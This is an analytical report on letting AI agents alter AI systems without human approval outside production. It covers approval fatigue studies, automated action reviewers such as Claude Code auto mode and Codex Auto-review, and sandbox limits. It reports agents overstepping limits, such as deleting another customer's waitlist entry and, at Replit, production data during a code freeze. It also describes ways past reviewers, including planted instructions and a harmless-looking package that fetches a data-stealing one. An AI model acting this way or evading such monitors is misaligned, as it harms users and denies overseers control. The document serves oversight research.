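# Letting AI agents change AI systems without human approval outside production: the case for a narrow exception and the standard it would need

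## The rule that people approve changes, and the exception proposed to it

Change control is how an organisation decides who may alter its computer systems and with whose permission. Usually, someone other than the author of a change reviews and approves it before it reaches the live system. The practice is older than AI, but it now has to cover AI agents, programs that can write, test and install changes with nobody watching. The response in official guides has mostly been to recommend that people keep approving important changes. The proposed exception would let an agent alter AI systems without that approval, but only in environments that serve no real users.

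### A missing question at an airline

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools, such as running code or editing files. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide describes an agent as usually a large language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, and meant to run without continuous human intervention. For example, a program that cancels a passenger's flight is an agent, but a chatbot that only tells the passenger how to cancel it is not.

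Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, give the example of an airline whose customer-service agent can look up, change and cancel bookings. Suppose the airline also has a maintenance agent, which reads the records of past conversations and finds that the customer-service agent cancels bookings without asking the passenger whether to go ahead. The maintenance agent drafts a new line for the customer-service agent's system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation), telling it to confirm before any cancellation. In Wang and Qi's version, the platform that hosts the agent reads the records and drafts the edit, a language model approves it, and it goes live with no person involved. The dispute is over whether an edit should go live this way.

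The fault is realistic. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a collection of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents, includes an airline whose written policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit yes. Wang and Qi count a missing confirmation among the ordinary mistakes that agents make on these tasks. Their baseline agent solved just over half of the tasks.

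Human approval of a change means a person's decision to allow that specific change before it takes effect. In the story, the airline gives this approval when it allows an instruction that will govern every later cancellation, whereas the passenger permits only one cancellation.

### From draft to release

Production is the live environment, where the customer-service agent talks to real passengers and controls real bookings. Non-production environments are for building or testing: the development machine on which someone writes the new line, a test system with invented passengers, and a staging copy that imitates production for final testing. Release is the step that moves a change from these environments into production.

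Some non-production environments are also bounded, meaning that technical limits, rather than the agent's good behaviour, determine what the agent can reach and affect. Engineers usually call these sandboxes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of restricting a system's ability to post to the internet or edit a computer's files. A test system with a working password to the live booking database would be non-production but not bounded.

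A change normally passes through these places in order. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* reprints the explanation of change control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security measures, which lists the stages as proposal, justification, implementation, testing, review and disposition, with change advisory boards approving changes. *CM-3 Configuration Change Control* reproduces an enhancement from the same catalogue, under which organisations test, validate and document a change before they finish installing it. At the airline, the maintenance agent would write its line into a copy of the prompt and run the altered agent against simulated passengers, some wanting to cancel and others only asking what cancelling would cost. If the results hold up in staging, an employee reads the edit and the test results, then approves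 or rejects the change. After release, someone watches the live figures, ready to restore the old prompt.

LinkedIn already runs something close to this on real customers. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that rewrites a support agent's system prompt, typically every week. A candidate prompt advances only after offline regression checks and a staged rollout, and the system can return to the previous version if something goes wrong. In a two-week randomised trial on live traffic, the new workflow, of which the evolving prompts were one part, raised the share of cancellation conversations that finished without a handoff from 61.9 to 66.6 per cent. More important for change control, LinkedIn ships these edits as configuration updates and not as new code, so a company that required approval only for new code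 would let a rewritten prompt through without approval.

### What there is to change

Wang and Qi write an agent as *A* = (*θ*, *p*, *T*, *K*), where *θ* is the model's weights, *p* the system prompt, *T* the descriptions of the agent's tools and *K* its skills. An AI change is any step from *A* to an altered *A′*. Their notation leaves out the code around the model. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) calls this harness code and counts it and the agent's stored memory as separate targets. The notation also leaves out the tests used to judge whether a change is good. The airline could try to fix its cancellation problem in any of these places.

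| Part | What it is | A fix for the cancellation fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model, which training sets | Train the model further on conversations in which the agent asked first |
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | Add a line about confirming |
| Tools | Functions the agent can call | Make the cancellation function reject any call without a passenger's confirmation |
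| Skills | Reusable instructions and materials for a recurring task | Rewrite the procedure for cancellations |
| Surrounding code | The program that coordinates model calls and runs the tools | Hold each cancellation until the passenger has replied |
| Tests | The cases and judges that a change must satisfy | Add a simulated passenger who only asks about the fee |

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) mainly distinguishes updates to the model from updates to the scaffolding, which includes prompts, memory and tools. This distinction is useful for approval because a person can read a sentence added to a prompt and form some idea of its effect, but nobody can read a change to a few billion weights. But a single method can alter several parts at once, as *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* points out, and a short edit to a tool may do more harm than a round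 of training. The table includes tests, even though passengers never encounter them, because an agent that is allowed to edit the tests can make any of its other changes pass.

### Why organisations want a person's approval

The oldest reason is separation of duties, the principle that whoever writes a change should not also approve its release into production. To comply with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of rules for handling card data, Stanford University IT's *Change Control Policy* requires separate duties and roles for development or test environments and for production, with access controls in place. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4* reproduces the clause behind this requirement, which aims for accountability "such that only reviewed and approved changes are deployed." NIST's *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* describes a stricter version for selected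 components, called dual authorisation, in which two qualified people must approve and carry out the change, and organisations consider rotating the job to prevent collusion. These rules assume that the second party is separate from the first. If the airline let one copy of a model draft the prompt and another copy approve it, the paperwork would show two parties, but both copies might well make the same mistake.

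Accountability is a separate reason to require approval. Under dual authorisation, two people answer for the change and have the skill to judge it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario without that accountability, in which several agents jointly approve payments or update records, something goes wrong, and fragmented logs make it hard to determine which component or design choice was at fault. An approval at least identifies who made the decision, even if that person read carelessly. This is perhaps why organisations keep approvals that catch very little.

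Most people would first say that requiring human approval helps catch errors, and agents make plenty of them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued advice in August after an agent working on a task for its user removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. The user had not explicitly approved the step, and the agent could not reverse it. The directorate recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do. How often reviewers notice such errors is a separate question that can be measured.

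Some of these reasons apply less strongly than others in a sandbox. No passenger loses a seat because of an error in a test system, so the case for catching the error before it happens is much weaker. Duties remain separate as long as a person still decides on release. Accountability is more difficult, because someone has to answer for giving the agent the sandbox and for whatever the agent does if the sandbox fails to contain it.

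### Control and oversight

Approval is only one of the ways people manage an AI system. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how writers on management and on AI describe these methods, and finds that they often conflate control with oversight. The paper defines control as part of running an operation, acting before or during it to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or sits at the level of policy and governance, and it finds failures, repairs them or gives managers a motive to avoid the next one. For example, a booking system's rule that rejects unconfirmed cancellations is a control, while an audit of last month's cancellations is oversight. Oversight can also be preventive, as when a team attacks a system before launch to look for flaws, but a control is then needed to act on what the team finds.

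Under this division, human approval is a form of control. So is a sandbox, which Manheim and Homewood list among the technical controls, alongside programmed constraints and rule-based limits. The exception would therefore replace one control with another and leave oversight unchanged, which is more modest than "no human approval" suggests. But they say technical control can do without real-time human judgment only where someone has clearly defined in advance what the system may and may not do. Where that definition has gaps, some continuing human involvement is necessary, so the exception is only as good as the definition of the sandbox.

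Their classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In their example of a production line with a human inspector at the end, the inspector oversees the system from outside if it includes only the machines, but is part of how the line controls its output if it includes the inspector too. Approval at release can also be described both ways. From the perspective of the maintenance agent in its sandbox, it is a review of finished work, but from a passenger's perspective it is a control, because nothing has yet reached the live system.

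In most official writing, "human oversight" has a wider sense that covers all supervision of a system by people, including review after the fact and the power to stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review as human oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it in real time and reviewing the result. Some developers resorted to sandboxes because they could never be certain what an agent would do, whatever limits they had set.

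Unlike other forms of oversight, approval applies to a specific action and comes before it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage software on Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many machines), has both features. Its gateway suspends the agent's request and shows a person the exact arguments and a preview of the effect. Any approval covers only that request and expires. The timing matters as much as the specificity. If an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control."

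### Three readings of the exception

People who say an agent should be free to make changes without approval outside production can mean different things, depending on how broadly they interpret the approval rule.

On the release reading, the rule covers only the step into production. Part of PCI DSS takes this form. As Cloudaware reproduces it, requirement 6.5.1 concerns changes to system components "in the production environment", and a separate requirement keeps pre-production environments separate from production. If that were the whole rule, the maintenance agent could repeatedly rewrite its copy of the prompt in a sandbox without breaking it. The agent would need no exception, and a standard that granted one would only permit what the rule already allowed.

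On the sandbox reading, the rule covers every change in any environment, and work in a bounded environment is a true exception to it. Published rules can be this broad. Under NIST's control, as worded in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, each organisation determines which types of change it controls, then reviews them and approves or disapproves them. An airline that listed "system prompts" without mentioning environments would bring every test copy under the rule, and under an enhancement to the control it would use automated means to prohibit each change until it was approved. The Australian directorate's August advice to approve agent actions is about as broad on its face, and so is the red line that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in 2024 against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval.

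*Containing the Autonomous Operator* shows what the exception looks like once somebody writes it down.

| What the agent does | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Proposes a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges it |
| Makes a change | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to people | A person approves |
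| Deletes | A person approves | A person approves | Blocked |

The scheme covers infrastructure in general, not AI changes in particular. In its bottom row, an agent may make other changes to a development system freely, but a person must still approve deletions. So the need for approval depends on the proposed action as well as the environment.

The live reading goes furthest, letting some low-risk changes enter production unapproved. Wang and Qi's own version of the airline story ends this way, at least for edits to prompts, tools and skills, though their platform still requires human sign-off for changes to weights. The live reading has respectable support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and proposes that they decide at defined points according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity.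 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and reserve human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. But both papers discuss actions, and an action usually affects less than a change does. A mistaken cancellation strands one passenger, while a badly worded line in the system prompt affects every conversation until someone removes it.

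On the sandbox reading, the maintenance agent may draft its line, try it on invented passengers, throw it away and start again without asking, but an employee must approve the line before release. On the live reading, real passengers could be dealing with the new instruction before anyone at the airline has read it. The sandbox reading is the main one to test, because it gives the agent some freedom without yet exposing anyone outside the company to the change. The live reading is a harder case that needs further argument.

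## How well human approval and automated review work

In 2026, several groups measured how often people catch an AI agent's mistakes when they have to approve its actions. Nearly all of their evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine. These agents traditionally stop before certain actions, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and ask the developer to click to allow or refuse. Each click decides a single action, not a lasting change, so the results apply only loosely to changes like the airline's new prompt line.

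### One dangerous command in each session

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which a model reviews actions and allows or blocks them in the person's place.

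The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that the testers blocked. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
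| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and auto mode allowed it, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is 800 more than the testers would have stopped on their own, but only six more than auto mode would have. The testers also did worse on the commands that auto mode let through, where a second check would have been most useful. They blocked 137 (14.6 per cent) of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, but only six (5.2 per cent) of the 116 that it let through. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116.

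The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is usually called approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after answering a long run of prompts, nearly all of them harmless. But fatigue explains the smaller part of the failure. Testers who had barely started still approved some 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would not have solved the problem.

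There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6 per cent rate applies to developers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result while announcing that the product would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a directory had been deleted. A developer who could lose a company's only copy of a database may well read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and auto mode is best placed to recognise clear dangers. And Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused, which matters because a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100 per cent. Still, the testers would have had to refuse more than six times as many of the dangerous commands to match auto mode, and a more realistic setting seems very unlikely to close that gap.

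In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. But Willison pointed out that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the commands through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

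According to Anthropic, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This figure alone proves little about how carefully they review, because if 97 of every 100 prompts are harmless, a perfectly attentive person will approve 97 of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the requests that reach it, so a high approval rate can occur without fatigue. To tell careful review from habitual approval, somebody has to plant cases with known right answers, as Anthropic's vendor did.

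The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve before it starts work. Many of those rejections must concern taste or cost rather than danger, but they suggest that people engage with proposals that are infrequent, in ordinary language and about something they have a view on. Approval at release, where an employee reads one finished edit with its test results, is closer to judging a plan than to answering a prompt, so the response to plans is a better clue to how well it would work.

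Many users no longer approve each action an agent takes. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any Python program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had the same Python rule. They also found a configuration file that always allowed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to launch another Codex with its checks turned off. A company that replaces prompts with an automated reviewer may therefore lose very little human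 oversight.

Anthropic has since gone further. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or an administrator chooses another mode.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database. About 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level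 of severity.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval because their work is risky. The sample contains only sessions that the monitoring flagged, so neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use. If the monitoring tends to flag different kinds of session in the two modes, the comparison could be biased in either direction.

### Tired reviewers and unreadable prompts

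Approval fatigue also appears in code review, where a person reads a proposed change to a program and accepts it or asks for corrections. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent. The size of the changes stayed about the same, and the approval rate for code written by people in the same repositories fell. The paper attributes the pattern to habit under a growing workload. Some reviewers may instead have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually fine, and we can't tell from the approval rate which explanation is right. Either way, this evidence is closer to the airline's case than the clicks are, because an edit to a system prompt is also finished text that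 someone reads before accepting.

Even a fresh reviewer can judge only what the approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks like routine installation, but approving it also approves every instruction inside the script.

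People do better when the prompt is in plain language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of errands and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task, and 7 went beyond it, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words, including the amount of money or the recipient involved. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions. A good part of the overreach they allowed was fairly innocent. Thirty of these 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport, unasked, to confirm a flight. Excluding that call,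 they blocked about two-thirds of the overreach.

The difference from 13.6 per cent is large, but wording is only one possible cause. People looking for something rare tend to miss it, and Anthropic's testers met a single bad command among many good ones, whereas more than a third of the prompts in Yan's study deserved a refusal. Yan's participants also answered 18 prompts rather than dozens.

Yan also tested a combination of model and person, in which a model handled eight of the necessary actions by itself and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants blocked only 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions, even though they had fewer prompts to answer and a much higher share of those prompts were bad. An automated reviewer that escalates only suspicious cases may therefore not make people look harder at them.

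*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked how often they approved each of seven types of action without looking closely. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21 per cent said they did so often or very often, and for using the internet or other outside services, 36 per cent did. At least one type of action was often approved this way by 64 per cent of respondents. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code were hardly more careful with actions. Of these developers, 61 per cent often approved at least one type without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the other respondents, and the difference could easily be chance.

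Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, against 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure somebody also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. People who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This may be because the diff gave them something definite to look at.

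The survey measures only reported habits, not mistakes, and approving a familiar command without studying it can be sensible. Wu and colleagues did not draw a random sample, and screening for careless or automated answers cut 583 submissions to 203. People can also supervise without approving each action, and 57 per cent of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. Only 20 per cent kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, so most would have had little record to check if they missed a bad action.

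Developers also consider where an agent is working when they decide what to permit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that the environment mattered alongside the risk of the action and its fit with the task. People were generally comfortable with bounded, low-risk access but stricter about sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating a long run of approvals as a settled preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

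Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe if reviewers' attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires, in which each extra request leaves less attention for the rest. In that model, a guard that sends five hundred actions a day to its reviewer can lead to a worse outcome than one that sends five. The result depends on how the model represents fatigue and does not come from experiments on people, but Anthropic's figures for long sessions are consistent with it. To measure how attentive its own reviewers are, an organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many they catch, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The paper also recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it.

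### How an automated reviewer works

Auto mode puts every proposed action through a series of checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who types "cancel my job" to an agent with access to a shared computing cluster. Reading files passes immediately, because it is on a fixed list of actions that cannot alter anything. Editing a file inside the user's project normally passes too, because the user can inspect and reverse the edit later. If the agent searches the cluster, picks the job whose name looks most similar and issues a shell command to delete it, the command goes to the automated reviewer, a separate language model with more than twenty rules about what to block.

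That model works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. In the second, it reasons about anything it flagged before deciding. In this case it should block the deletion, since the agent guessed which job the user meant and the job may belong to somebody else. The agent is then told why it was refused and instructed to find a safer route, not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If no person is available, the process ends.

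The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. The reviewer therefore sometimes lacks a relevant fact. For example, if the user never named a particular job, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent found it through a proper search or made it up.

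Adding a second stage to the automated review reduces needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. The share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent, though these figures come from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, too few to estimate the rate precisely. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

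Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off approval prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully read every one. The August experiment suggests that few people read prompts that carefully. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. Nobody reviews its individual actions there. When it needs to do something the sandbox prevents, it asks for permission, and under Auto-review a separate Codex agent reviews the request instead of a person. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect, then returns a decision with its reasons. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the policy mainly covers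 leaking private data, hunting for credentials, weakening security and causing irreversible damage. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox itself doesn't change.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times, so automated review cut interruptions by a factor of 240. But the sandbox prevented far more interruptions than the reviewer did, because more than nine-tenths of the actions never needed approval. The snapshot doesn't measure the reviewer's accuracy, since nobody reports how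 many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the same arrangement as company policy, with everyday actions running freely in a bounded environment and riskier ones stopping for review.

Trębacz and colleagues measured the accuracy of auto-review on test cases they had built. It blocked 90.3 per cent of actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 99.3 per cent of prompt injection attacks, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The researchers warn that auto-review is not a guarantee, because both people and models had found ways to mislead it. They add that it would offer little protection against a model deliberately hiding its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, where auto-review does not check actions.

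Auto mode has also done well in outside tests, though the results are hard to interpret. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time even without a reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. The benefit of a reviewer is clearer in the same test's OpenAI results, where Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. In a separate exercise, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

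Willison describes an attack that might still work. A software package tells the agent to use a second package to fetch some files before running its tests, and the second package steals the user's data. The command to fetch the second package looks ordinary. The automated reviewer, like the developer faced with "python3 setup.py", would be judging a name without seeing the contents.

### When the request leaves the limits unstated

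The results so far mostly concern actions that anyone who understood them would call dangerous. Much of an agent's everyday risk comes instead from normal commands aimed at the wrong target. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AmPermBench, to test auto mode on such cases. It contains 128 requests from four kinds of routine operations work: cancelling old computing jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and removing old branches of code. The requests vary in how precisely they are worded, how many targets they might cover and how important the affected system is. The wording ranges from naming a single job to cancel to remarking that some stale jobs could use attention. For each request, an answer key lists the targets the agent may touch. Close to these are others it must leave alone, such as a colleague's jobs.

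Ji and colleagues ran the requests in isolated containers with imitation commands, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. It attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unauthorised according to the answer key, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4). Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the reviewing model. It blocked 29.7 per cent of the unauthorised ones and 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones, which is no better than blocking about 30 per cent of them at random.

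When the request concerned an important system, such as the production queue, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent, but the share of authorised actions it blocked rose more, from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent. The agent completed 32.8 per cent of tasks safely and correctly under auto mode, and 29.7 per cent with no reviewer.

Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they wrote their tasks to be ambiguous, whereas Anthropic used cases from its staff's ordinary work. They also ran each request only once, with a single model, and used another language model to label the actions, although a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, so it does not show whether people would have done better. The person who typed the request knows whose jobs they meant, but they might not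 notice a colleague's job number after dozens of prompts in one afternoon.

Agents handle vague requests badly. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested several agents on operations tasks with vague instructions and found that between 55.8 and 67.8 per cent of runs crossed at least one boundary. The vagueness mainly led agents to guess what the user wanted and carry on, rather than to fail.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the AmPermBench tasks on current versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). The automated reviewers allowed 54, 93 and 80 per cent of the unauthorised actions respectively. Yang and colleagues then examined whether anyone could have known that these actions were unauthorised. For 132 of the 143, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the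 user's request nor in anything the agent had seen. In the vaguest version of the job task, for instance, the user mentions "the stale jobs", but the answer key permits cancelling only the user's own, so a human colleague given the same request might well have cancelled the same jobs.

So they added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, then had the same reviewers assess the same recorded actions again.

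| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed: original request | Unauthorised actions allowed: limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Authorised actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, which is unusual, because a stricter reviewer normally misses less but raises more false alarms, as Anthropic's two stages illustrate. More powerful models did not reduce both. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with a stronger model as the reviewer. Claude Code's misses dropped from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict at the second stage, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, its false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Extra facts alone did not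 help much either. Across ten model settings, the average miss rate was 58 per cent with the standard information and 59 per cent when the reviewer also had the results of earlier commands and the details of each target. When the request stated the limits, adding the same facts cut misses from 9 per cent to 1. For example, knowing that a job belongs to Alex doesn't help a reviewer until it has been told that the agent may act only on Sam's jobs.

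The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. Under the original requests, 91 of the 384 task runs ended with unauthorised changes. When the agents restarted the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions.

Codex's reviewer still approved some unauthorised actions when limits were stated. In one of the two runs with stated limits, it rated 76 of 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the damage would be small or reversible. It approved these 16 even though it had the rule and recognised that they broke it, so an instruction to a model is a weaker limit than a sandbox that makes the action impossible.

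Yang and colleagues also wrote their sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, which most users won't manage. Yan's experiment gives some idea of what people do when they set the limits themselves. One group could decide in advance whether the assistant might always act, must ask or must never act when spending, sending, deleting or reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach, and they blocked about 20 percentage points less of it than people who had set no rules and answered every prompt.

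## What makes an environment bounded and separate from production

An automated reviewer can identify that an action breaks a rule and still approve it, and people approve most of what agents propose. The exception for work in a sandbox therefore depends heavily on how well the sandbox limits what an agent can reach. If an agent can't reach anything that matters, nobody needs to judge each of its actions correctly. But several companies have wrongly believed that an environment limited their agents, and some found out only after an agent had damaged or broken into something real.

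### Six ways across the edge

The technical limits that make an environment bounded have to hold whatever the agent tries to do. The design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* similarly requires every safeguard to work even when an attacker has complete control of the agent. An airline checking whether its test system is bounded should therefore ask how much damage any program could do with the maintenance agent's connections, files and passwords, rather than how the agent usually behaves there.

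No useful environment is completely sealed. The maintenance agent needs a model to run on, past conversations to read and a way to hand over its finished prompt. So a definition of a bounded environment has to cover each way the agent's work could affect the world outside.

| What can cross | How it could happen at the airline | The limit that a bounded environment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | The test system sends a request to an outside website | Outgoing connections fail unless they go to a short list of addresses |
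| Credentials | A configuration file contains the password to the live booking database | No credential within the agent's reach works outside the environment |
| Shared data | The test system and the live system use the same table of bookings | The agent works on its own copy, which the live system never reads |
| Computing resources | Thousands of simulated passengers slow down the machines that serve real ones | The agent has a fixed quota on separate machines |
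| Code passed on for release | The new prompt line goes into the live system | Changes leave by one route, which includes a check |
| People who act on results | An employee reads a test report and cancels a real booking | Staff follow the normal procedure for any live action they take |

Engineers can close the routes for traffic, credentials, data and computing resources almost completely. The routes through code and people are harder to close, because the agent's work is useless until some of it leaves the sandbox and somebody relies on it. At best, an organisation can leave one exit for that work and check what goes through it.

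The limits also have to cover indirect connections. If the test system cannot reach the internet but can reach an internal server that can, a single weakness in that server could give the agent internet access.

### Environments that were separate only in name

The label "non-production" describes what people use an environment for, and an agent working there may still be able to reach production. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted data from the app's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's instructions had included eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production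 data, which "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025).

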